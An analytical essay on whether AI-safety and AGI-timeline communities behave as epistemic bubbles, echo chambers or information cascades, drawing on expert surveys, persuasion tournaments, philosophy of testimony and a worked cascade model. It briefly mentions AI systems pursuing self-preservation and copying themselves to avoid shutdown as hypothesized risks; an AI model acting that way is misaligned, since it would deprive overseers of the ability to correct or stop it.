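The fullest account of the social ties in AI safety is *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. It describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, and says that almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading laboratory. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so the publication had little to gain by exaggerating the insularity.

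The article also repeats a list that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, posted on LessWrong in 2023. He had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, and they tended to give three reasons:

- "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."
- They don't know how to write machine learning papers.
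- They are too busy with other things, and nobody wants to.

The first reason comes close to describing an epistemic bubble from the inside. The others have more to do with the time and effort of writing papers, which are harder to justify if you think time is short. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel that there is no time to stand around writing. Short timelines may therefore keep people away from the referees and conference audiences who would question them. Safety researchers can fairly reply that peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and that anyone can read and criticise a preprint or a forum post.

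If safety researchers are missing outside voices, we should be able to find things they don't know. Transformer reports that researchers who study language processing see this in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They complain that newcomers to the field keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. That is a good sign that the newcomers are missing outside work, but it concerns research methods. The article doesn't identify any argument for late AGI that safety researchers haven't heard, and such arguments do reach them. Ege Erdil, for example, argued for later dates in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo.

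### What sceptics have not heard

People who doubt that AI is dangerous may be missing arguments too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew some terms from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than people, and of 33% for the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

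The experts who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. This fits the bubble account, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which means that each explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And a person can know an argument without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but fewer than half as many knew the term "instrumental convergence".

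Only 10% of the people Field invited took part. If people interested in safety were more likely to respond, sceptics in general may know even less of this literature than his respondents did. The safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar with some of the harder concepts in ordinary machine learning.

In the survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. The statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry, so we can't infer from these scores how far apart the two groups' timelines are.

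Field also tested exposure directly by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. But a few minutes of reading is little exposure, and only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 per text, so he could have detected only a large effect.

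A live event had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening at Harvard where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

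This is roughly what we would expect if newcomers had the most arguments left to hear. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they gave their second answers right after hearing the speaker's case. The newcomers' estimates also moved away from those of better-informed attendees. Estimates had not depended on familiarity before the event, but afterwards the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones. In terms of the ten arguments, these newcomers may have just heard the six.

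### Months of argument between the two sides

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts with opposing views. Some of the experts specialized in AI and others in different subjects. Over four months and four stages, participants forecast threats to humanity and explained their reasoning. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so anyone who knew an argument that the other side had missed had a reason to share it.

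Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence like good Bayesians, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially about a distant future where their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. On the questions that came due by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

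They found that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts of that risk to be higher than they were. This finding does look like the effect of an epistemic bubble, since people who mostly hear from those who agree with them could easily make that mistake.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many of the tournament's participants had never really encountered the case for extinction by AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough to absorb it. The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, answers much of this objection. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video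 calls, all about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but odds better show how much persuasion was still needed. The worried side's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the beginning and about 210 times at the end. If each argument changed the odds by a factor of 2, the two sides started more than eight arguments apart and closed the distance by less than one. Not all of this movement came from argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to growing attention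 to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that a lack of exposure to each other's arguments can't explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much exposure would have changed people's views more. He is probably right about these 22 people, since they could summarise each other's arguments well, which would be hard if they hadn't heard them.

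Rosenberg and colleagues are more cautious, and call their results moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had engaged too little or misunderstood each other. Their caution is justified because they recruited people who disagreed strongly, so people who could easily be persuaded by a good argument were less likely to qualify. The worried experts also came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism movement. It is also not unusual for such projects to end without anyone changing their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scientists who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

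The two sides seem to have stayed apart because they gave different weight to arguments they had both heard. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried participants were also readier to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems actually do something dangerous. So an argument worth a factor of 2 to one side might have been worth a factor of 1.2 to the other, and repeating it would not have helped.

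Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both sides what could change their minds by 2030. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Another informative question for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would see a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new information.

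### What the same studies found about timelines

All of these shifts are in forecasts of risk rather than timelines, and someone who expects AGI in 2030 can also expect it to go well. On one timeline question, the two sides of the 2023 project almost completely agreed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

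But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, the worried side's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This question is partly about power, so the 405-year gap isn't the difference between two dates for AGI. The sceptics expected very capable machines this century, but they also expected people to stay in charge for centuries afterwards. The two sides did also disagree about how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, which Rosenberg and colleagues list among the main sources of disagreement.

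In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts also disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive, which was defined as a year in which world output beats its previous record by more than 15%. Rose Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070 and the median expert 16%. The experts' odds were about five times the superforecasters'. This gap is far smaller than the one over catastrophe in the later project, although the people and the questions were different.

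The available figures allow only a rough check of whether the tournament changed anyone's timeline. The superforecasters who answered the survey had given a median of 2.75% during the tournament for the same event by 2100. Their later estimate for 2070 was higher, though an event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so either they had become slightly less sceptical or answers this small vary by a percentage point. The experts who answered the survey had given 16.9% for 2100, close to their later 16% for 2070. Neither group's answers suggest that the two were close to agreement.

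Hadshar also tried the superforecasters' assumptions in a model that Epoch AI published in 2023, which turns assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms into a probability of transformative AI by each year. The model gave 76% by 2070 with Epoch's own assumptions, and 53% with the superforecasters' lower forecasts for spending and algorithms. Missing facts about these trends would therefore explain only the gap between 76% and 53%, which is much smaller than the gap between 53% and the 3.75% that the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Some of the larger gap may come from the demanding test of 15% growth, because the model works from computing power and not from economic output. The rest presumably comes from doubt that this kind of calculation can predict such a change at all. The superforecasters could not have discussed Epoch's model, which appeared after the tournament,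 but at least one team had considered similar work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

The disagreement that remained after these exchanges counts against the simplest bubble hypothesis, in which people differ only because they have heard different arguments. If that were true, the two sides should have ended up close together, but they remained far apart on risk. The evidence is weaker for timelines because the comparison over time is so rough. It also comes from volunteers who spent weeks with their opponents. An engineer who has discussed AGI only with her colleagues may still not have heard most of the arguments against her view. If she responded as the volunteers did, she would probably change her view a little on hearing them, then argue that they deserve less weight than her own.

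## Echo chambers and distrust of outsiders

An engineer at an AI laboratory may give little weight to an outsider's argument that AGI will arrive late because she examined it and found it poor, or because of who made it. Nguyen reserves the term "echo chamber" for communities whose members have learned to discount arguments because they come from outsiders. Hearing more outside arguments can even make these members surer of their views.

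### What makes an echo chamber

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another much more than they trust outsiders. Members create this gap in trust by inflating the standing of insiders and discrediting outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. To belong, people must also accept certain core beliefs, including beliefs that justify the gap.

The condition about core beliefs keeps the definition from covering every group of like-minded people. Members of a chess club trust one another about chess, but joining doesn't require believing that outsiders lie about it. Similarly, a company isn't an echo chamber just because its employees expect AGI by 2030. It would become one if fitting in there also required believing that people who expect AGI later are foolish or dishonest.

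Nguyen adapted the idea from a 2008 book by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella about Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and other conservative broadcasters in the United States. Jamieson and Cappella described an echo chamber as an enclosed group that amplifies the voices inside it and shields them from rebuttal. In their account, Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, developed a private vocabulary with his listeners, and explained away opposing views in terms that made the people who held them look untrustworthy. This left loyal listeners with very few sources they could believe.

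Nguyen thinks people probably build or maintain most echo chambers on purpose, because they are useful for holding power, but his definition doesn't require that anyone intend them or that their members be foolish. We all have to trust other people about most things, and once someone has accepted the discrediting beliefs, what she goes on to believe is "surprisingly close to rational". He suspects that echo chambers have formed around diets, child-rearing, some academic subdisciplines and CrossFit.

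Every plausible real case he has come across also has what he calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. He illustrates it with a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the cult, and that these ghosts will try to hide their existence by calling the believers lunatics. When an outsider does call them lunatics, the insult has no effect on their belief in the ghosts, because their leader told them to expect it. They also have some reason to trust him more, since his prediction came true.

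### How a warning disarms a critic

The philosopher Endre Begby coined the term "evidential preemption" for the practice of warning people that others will disagree. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, starts from the idea that if I am justified in believing what someone tells me, I am also justified in assuming that she based her view on a large and fair sample of the evidence. If she then adds that others will say the opposite, I can assume that she has already considered their reasons, so I learn nothing new when they disagree. In a book chapter with the same title, he compares the effect to an inoculation.

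Some invented numbers show how this works. A listener gives an 80% chance to the claim that AGI will arrive early, and then hears a sceptic dissent. She thinks he is a fairly good judge, who would dissent with probability 0.3 if the claim were true and 0.9 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, her belief should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57%

Now suppose that a colleague has taught her that sceptics always dissent, whatever the facts. Both probabilities become 1, and her belief is

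(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 80%

She has heard the same words from the same man and has not changed her mind. Her arithmetic is correct, so whether her view is justified depends only on whether her colleague was right about sceptics.

It takes another calculation to show how the sceptic can strengthen her trust in the colleague. Say she is 60% sure that her colleague is a good guide to AI. She gives early AGI a 90% chance if he is and a 65% chance if he isn't, which averages out at the same 80%. When he predicts that a sceptic will dissent, she thinks a good guide would be right 95% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. The sceptic duly dissents, and her trust in the colleague rises to

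(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 70.4%

Her belief in early AGI then becomes

0.704 × 0.9 + 0.296 × 0.65 ≈ 83%

The sceptic has made her more confident of the claim he was attacking, but only because she thinks a poor guide would often have got the prediction wrong. Anyone who follows AI can predict that a famous sceptic will be sceptical, so the colleague deserves almost no credit for predicting it.

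Butzer (2024) argues in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning can affect when the listener lowers her belief, but not by how much. If you ask a stranger the time and she says that other people may tell you it is 4 PM, but it is 2 PM, you should trust her less than if she had just said 2 PM, because she has told you that people disagree. Similarly, the listener should lower her belief when her colleague warns her about the sceptic. If she still thinks the sceptic is a fairly good judge, she should lower it to 57% at that moment and keep it there when he speaks. The philosopher Thomas Kelly made much the same objection.

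If the colleague says only that the sceptic will dissent, he is giving her evidence against early AGI. But if he says that the sceptic would dissent whatever the facts, he is telling her to ignore that evidence, and she needs a reason to believe him. Butzer limits his argument to warnings that don't attack the critic's character, and Begby treats discrediting the critic as a separate technique. Nguyen's echo chambers depend on discrediting critics, so Butzer's objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

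In a 2024 reply to Kelly, which Butzer quotes, Begby defends preemption in cases where the listener has good reason to trust one expert and knows nothing about the other. Butzer answers that the listener has still learned that an apparently sincere person disagrees, and should take this into account at once, even if the effect is small. He thinks a warning works only as well as the listener's existing reasons for trusting the speaker. A professor of constitutional law can give you good reason to ignore what people in a bar say about a Supreme Court ruling, but not what an equally eminent professor says. With AI timelines, a laboratory researcher and a sceptical cognitive scientist are more like the two professors, since each knows relevant things the other doesn't.

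### Looking for distrust in timeline communities

Most people distrust some groups, often with good reason. Nguyen says that if someone supports sexual orientation conversion therapy, he would disregard their views on every moral and social topic. He also says that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the Nazi party's rise would have done well to distrust most people around him. In an echo chamber, however, members discredit outsiders whether or not the outsiders are reliable. The signs of an echo chamber are therefore that members dismiss outsiders as a class because of who the outsiders are or what they want, and that an outsider's arguments and past record make no difference.

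The nearest thing to an accusation of this kind from inside a timeline community is an October 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a post urging people to name those whose forecasts they had adopted. The commenter thought that members also practised "anti-deference", rejecting people who are arguably experts because their views contradict the dominant story about AI. The examples were the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning. The commenter suggested that if Marcus said deep learning could never support AGI, and nobody in AI safety took him seriously, members might react by expecting AGI even sooner.

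In the earlier example, a sceptic who dissents whatever the facts leaves the listener at 80%. His dissent would raise her belief only if she thought him more likely to dissent when AGI is near than when it isn't, which would be stranger than ignoring him. If we swap the two original probabilities, so that he dissents with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, she goes up to 92%. Few people are so reliably wrong, but Napolitano says in *Echo Chambers*, a survey of the philosophical debate, that people in hostile groups sometimes treat the other side this way.

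If the comment is accurate, members are dismissing critics for their conclusions, which would fit Nguyen's account well. But the comment is weak evidence, because the commenter wrote about what members might do and didn't describe anyone whose timeline had shortened after hearing Marcus. Someone also replied in agreement, and people in an echo chamber don't usually agree when told they are unfair to outsiders. The commenter also complained that the community ignores whole fields, including mainstream cognitive science, the history of technology and corporate intellectual property law. This is omission without distrust, and members could correct it by reading about those fields.

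Another commenter under the same post said they had mostly accepted the account of dangerous AI given by an insider, Eliezer Yudkowsky, because he seemed so much cleverer. But they had recently moved to a later date under the influence of Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate. In this case, trusting particular people didn't protect short timelines from criticism.

Timeline communities also have a private vocabulary, as Limbaugh's listeners did. For instance, they use "gears-level" to describe an understanding of how the parts of something work together. This vocabulary is weak evidence of an echo chamber, because nearly every technical field has its own jargon.

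### How sceptics fare on the forum

The sceptical posts on the Effective Altruism Forum show only that members can hear outsiders. Nguyen makes a similar point against researchers who tried to disprove echo chambers by showing that people read news from both political sides. We have to look at the replies to those posts to find out whether members distrust sceptics.

In April 2025, a user posted a list of reasons why AGI would not exist, or even be close, on 1 January 2030. One reason was that people with short timelines looked like an insular subculture whose members kept giving one another shorter and shorter estimates. The argument that followed was long and sometimes bad-tempered. Several people objected to the claim that AI was improving more slowly than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the sceptic eventually dropped the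 comparison. Another commenter offered someone who had defended the rapid pace of progress a bet of up to $10,000 against short timelines. Betting is a good way to counter an echo chamber because it pays whoever is right, whatever people think of them. This offer shows that sceptics were willing to back their views, but it doesn't show whether insiders were.

The angriest exchange was about ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The sceptic had listed seven OpenAI models that scored 0.0%. A user who expected AGI soon called this disingenuous, because newer results gave one of them 0.8% and another 1.5%. The sceptic replied that the 0.0% figures matched their source. Calling someone disingenuous discredits them in the way Nguyen describes. But a member of an echo chamber would not have needed to check the scores, whereas this user objected to particular numbers and gave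 reasons that the sceptic could answer.

A more anguished post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, followed in December 2025. A member of the movement predicted that a financial bubble in AI would burst, and asked other members to rethink their belief in imminent AGI, but expected that "nobody will listen to me now". Commenters took the argument seriously. The first agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how soon AGI would arrive, but thought the post too confident and argued that even a 10% chance of AGI in the near future would justify the movement's work on AI. Others discussed a survey in which 76% of AI experts said current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, and disagreed about whether "unlikely" might still mean more than 10%.

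The post also contains two observations about whether members judge an argument by who makes it. Its author was surprised that members had paid so little attention to a calculation by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Ord had calculated that another leap in ability through reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, might need a million times as much computing power. Members respected him, so distrust can't explain why they ignored the argument. But the author thought that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got through to many people with his doubts about near-term AI because they already listened to him. These are one person's impressions, and the two men made different arguments. A proper test would show all members the same argument, attributed to an insider for some and to a well-known sceptic for others.

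### The dispute over LEAP's question

Forum users also persuaded a research organisation to correct its published results. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published findings from the first three rounds of LEAP, the panel discussed above that gave later dates for AGI. For one question, panellists read three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI, and estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

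A sceptical forum user objected that panellists had forecast a share of votes, which is different from a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning the election. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The vote share she should forecast is

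0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions about the panel, someone who answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Nobody knows what the panellists assumed, and some probably misread the question. One later said on the forum that he had misread it.

The same user also said the institute should have made clear that the figures were for the best match of the three scenarios, because reality might not fit any of them closely. A member of the research team quickly agreed to add this. The user further complained that even the "slow" scenario involved a great deal of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and might push panellists towards higher forecasts. The researcher defended the choice of scenarios, replying that panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it as the closest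 match, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

The objection about votes and probabilities took longer. After several attempts, the critic handed it to another forum user, whose reputation and mathematical ability seemed likely to carry more weight. That user worked through the problem and discussed it with the institute, which had corrected its report and forum announcement by early December.

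The critic strongly doubted short timelines, putting the chance of AI reaching even the "slow" scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. The institute accepted two of the critic's objections and gave reasons for rejecting the third. If it had been dismissing sceptics as a class, it would have had no reason to assess each objection separately.

Handing the argument over does suggest that a critic's standing matters. But the second user also explained the problem more fully, so we can't tell whether the name or the explanation made the difference. The institute also wasn't defending a belief in early AGI, since it had presented the LEAP results as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. One of its researchers pointed out that the correction didn't affect the report's main findings. A laboratory whose staff have built their careers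 around short timelines might be slower to admit a mistake if correcting it made AGI look further away.

### Sceptics who distrust insiders

Sceptics can build echo chambers too, and their favourite ways of discrediting insiders are to call them salesmen or cultists.

The charge that a forecaster is selling something is reasonable when it concerns a particular person. It can justify discounting the forecast of a laboratory head who needs investors, but not concluding that AGI is far off. The charge becomes an echo chamber's discrediting belief when a sceptic applies it to everyone who expects AGI soon. The retired generals and former officials whose median forecast was 2032 mostly don't run AI companies, and a sceptic who says that they must be selling something too is no longer considering what each person has to gain.

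The charge of cultism can easily be circular. If a sceptic calls someone a cultist only because she expects AGI soon, he can't then dismiss her forecast because she is a cultist. Napolitano describes the same circularity in a group of climate change deniers. They distrust anyone who presents evidence for climate change, because that person disagrees with them, so no outsider could give them a reason to change their minds.

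The December 2025 post comes close to this. Its author calls the case for imminent AGI "eschatological arguments based on fake graphs and gut intuition", and asks whether beliefs of this kind have been right 0.00% of the time. The poor record of end-of-the-world prophecies is a fair reason to be wary of a new one. But we could also group AGI forecasts with engineers' predictions about machines they were building, which have sometimes been right, so the comparison with prophecy can't replace examining the graphs.

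The author also practises evidential preemption. The post warns that when the bubble bursts, believers will find a way to claim they were right, for example by saying that safety measures held AI back. A reader who accepts this warning will treat any such explanation as the predicted excuse, and would find it hard to notice if safety measures really had slowed progress. Even the prediction that nobody will listen can work this way, because a reader may take every unsympathetic reply as confirmation.

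However, the same post relies on Ord's calculation and on a forecast about AI-written code that, in the post author's view, Dario Amodei got wrong. The post is therefore judging insiders by their arguments and their record, which an echo chamber would prevent. A few scornful sentences don't make one writer, or sceptics in general, an echo chamber. To show that a group of sceptics was one, a critic would have to find that its members stopped trusting people who moved their forecasts to earlier dates, whatever reasons those people gave.

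### When distrust is deserved

Some philosophers think that distrusting outsiders is a fault only when the outsiders are reliable, since ignoring an unreliable source is good judgement. Napolitano reports that Jennifer Lackey defends epistemic bubbles on related grounds. Because our time and attention are limited, someone who chooses a few trustworthy sources and filters out the rest may end up with more accurate beliefs than someone who listens to everybody. Jeremy Fantl has similarly argued that echo chambers can protect true beliefs from misleading evidence.

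David Coady goes further and recommends that we stop using these words. He denies that echo chambers and filter bubbles have caused a crisis, and thinks we can say anything useful about them as well or better in other words. He also thinks the terms do harm, partly because they tend to narrow public debate.

The earlier example supports part of this objection. If the sceptic would dissent whatever the facts, 80% is the right answer, and a listener who lowered their estimate to 57% would be making a mistake. Someone in an echo chamber and someone who knows the sceptic well could do the same calculation and get the same result, but they would have formed their opinions of him differently. The person who knows him could point to occasions when he ignored strong evidence. If he has ever conceded a point or changed a forecast because of new evidence, he doesn't always dissent.

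But people who filter their sources need a way to tell when a source has become better or worse. Alex Worsnip argues that even reputable news organisations are biased in what they choose to report, and that we can detect this only by also reading sources that lean the other way. Similarly, an engineer who stopped reading sceptics in 2022 because they had underestimated AI wouldn't know if their later arguments were much better. Yuval Avnur adds that even a reliable echo chamber makes its members more prone to motivated reasoning, which gives them less justification for beliefs that happen to be true.

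Regina Rini and Neil Levy offer a different defence of trusting our own side. Levy thinks that people who share our values are less likely to deceive us, and Rini thinks that someone who agrees with us about what is right has shown good judgement by our own standards. These arguments may justify an AI safety researcher in trusting a colleague to be honest about the dangers of AI. They give her much less reason to think the colleague is good at predicting dates, since an honest person who shares her values can still be wrong by 20 years.

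Coady's advice is partly useful for timeline communities. A critic could name a sceptic whose arguments or record deserved more attention and show that laboratory staff had ignored them, which would be easier to check than the claim that the staff live in an echo chamber. But if members also had to distrust such sceptics in order to belong, we would need a name for that, and Nguyen's "echo chamber" is a good one. The forum disputes don't show this kind of distrust, but they are only a few conversations on one website, and people inside the laboratories may talk about sceptics quite differently.

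Lackey also defends the trust that members place in one another. Nguyen compared agreement in a bubble to a stack of identical newspapers, but Lackey replies that people who repeat what they have heard are rarely just copies. They have beliefs about how reliable the source is, watch for reasons to doubt it, and take responsibility for what they pass on. So a colleague who repeats someone else's forecast of AGI by 2030 adds some support for it if she would have spoken up had it looked wrong to her, but none if she would have repeated any date from a person she admired.

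## Information cascades and double-counted opinions

Copying someone who knows more than you do is often sensible, but if enough people do it, a group can lose most of what its members know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this as an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. The people in the model reason perfectly, don't care about fitting in, and trust everybody. They go wrong only because they can see each other's choices but not the reasons for them.

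### Four people in a queue

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to leave their jobs for AI safety work that will be worthwhile only if AGI is near. At the start, AGI is equally likely to be near or far. Each researcher has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees the choices of everyone ahead of her. If her evidence and those choices together leave the odds even, she tosses a coin.

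Ada goes first. She has only her own evidence, so she moves if it suggests AGI is near and stays put if it doesn't. Anyone watching can work out which way her evidence pointed.

Suppose Ada moves. Ben decides next, and if his evidence also points to near AGI, he moves too. If his evidence points the other way, it exactly cancels Ada's, and he tosses a coin to decide.

Say Ben moves as well, and Carla's evidence then points to AGI being far off. Ada's move makes the odds of near AGI 7 to 3. Ben's move is worth less, because a coin may have decided it: he would have moved with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if AGI is near, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it isn't. With her own evidence included, Carla's odds are

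(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.85 / 0.65) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.31 to 1, or 57%

So Carla moves, against her own evidence. She would have moved with either kind of evidence, so Dan learns nothing from her move. He is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him. After a thousand people have moved, an observer should be 75% confident that AGI is near, the same as when only Ada and Ben had moved.

If Ada and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carla starts afresh in Ada's position. To find how often the group goes wrong, write p for the chance that each person's evidence is right. Two people in a row both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and they split with probability p(1 − p). Since a split only restarts the process, we divide the first figure by the chance that they don't split:

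P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.7 this is 0.39 / 1.58, or about 25%. Cascades also start quickly, with a 0.04% chance that ten people choose without starting one.

Compare this with a group whose members show one another their evidence and go with the majority:

| How often each person's evidence is right | Endless queue is wrong | Three people who pool are wrong | Eleven people who pool are wrong |
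|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| 80% | 14% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | 3% | 0.03% |

Three people who share their evidence are right more often than a million who only watch each other's choices. If a hundred people each had independent evidence that was right 70% of the time and they pooled it, they would be wrong about once in 60,000 cases.

The group is wrong more often if the first person to give an opinion is slightly better informed than the rest. If Ada's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Ben does best to follow her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The group is then wrong 29% of the time, up from 25% when Ada was no better informed than the others. This should worry a community that takes its forecasts from whoever seems to have thought about the question most.

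Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a thousand people have followed Ada and Ben when someone publishes a report suggesting that AGI is far off. Such reports are right only 65% of the time. From watching the crowd, the next person had odds of 3.05 to 1 in favor of early AGI, and the report lowers them to 1.64 to 1. If her own evidence also points to late AGI, the odds fall to 0.70 to 1, and she keeps her job. Her choice depends on her evidence again, so the people behind her can learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such reports help when each signal is right 75% of the time. With no reports, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

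New AI models and test results come out constantly, and anyone can look at them, so a wrong cascade about AGI should be hard to sustain, whether it favors short or long timelines. However, people disagree about what a test result implies for AGI, and a result that both sides can read as support for their view won't break a cascade.

### Do people behave like this?

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model with two urns. One held two balls of type A and one of type B, and the other held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn without revealing which. Each subject privately saw one ball from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and earned money if the guess was right. In 56 rounds with these urns, earlier guesses leaned far enough one way to outweigh a subject's own ball. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds (73%).

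Later experiments cast doubt on the Bayesian explanation for cascades. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found little sign that subjects updated by Bayes' rule. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the experiment with 227 people and found that fewer than 10% could make the deductions involved.

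It is also easy to mistake a herd for a cascade. People act alike in both, but in a herd someone with strong enough contrary evidence would still choose differently, while in a cascade no private evidence that anyone could have would change their choice. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, so Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked subjects for their beliefs as well. We would need to know AI researchers' beliefs too. A hundred engineers who have all joined AI safety organisations may still hold very different views about when AGI will arrive, and some may have joined for the salary or because their friends were there.

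People who stubbornly follow their own evidence do worse themselves, but they help those who choose after them, because their choices still reveal that evidence. If AI researchers are as stubborn as Huck and Oechssler's subjects, cascades among them should be rarer and shorter than in the model.

### Careers hide more than forecasts do

The model depends on choices being coarse. Ada either moves or stays, and her move looks the same whether she thinks near AGI is 51% or 95% likely. Grants work this way too. One forum user says that more than five funders said they weren't interested in research on raising human intelligence because timelines were too short for it to matter. Another funder who heard about these refusals couldn't tell whether each funder had assessed the timelines or one had and the others went along.

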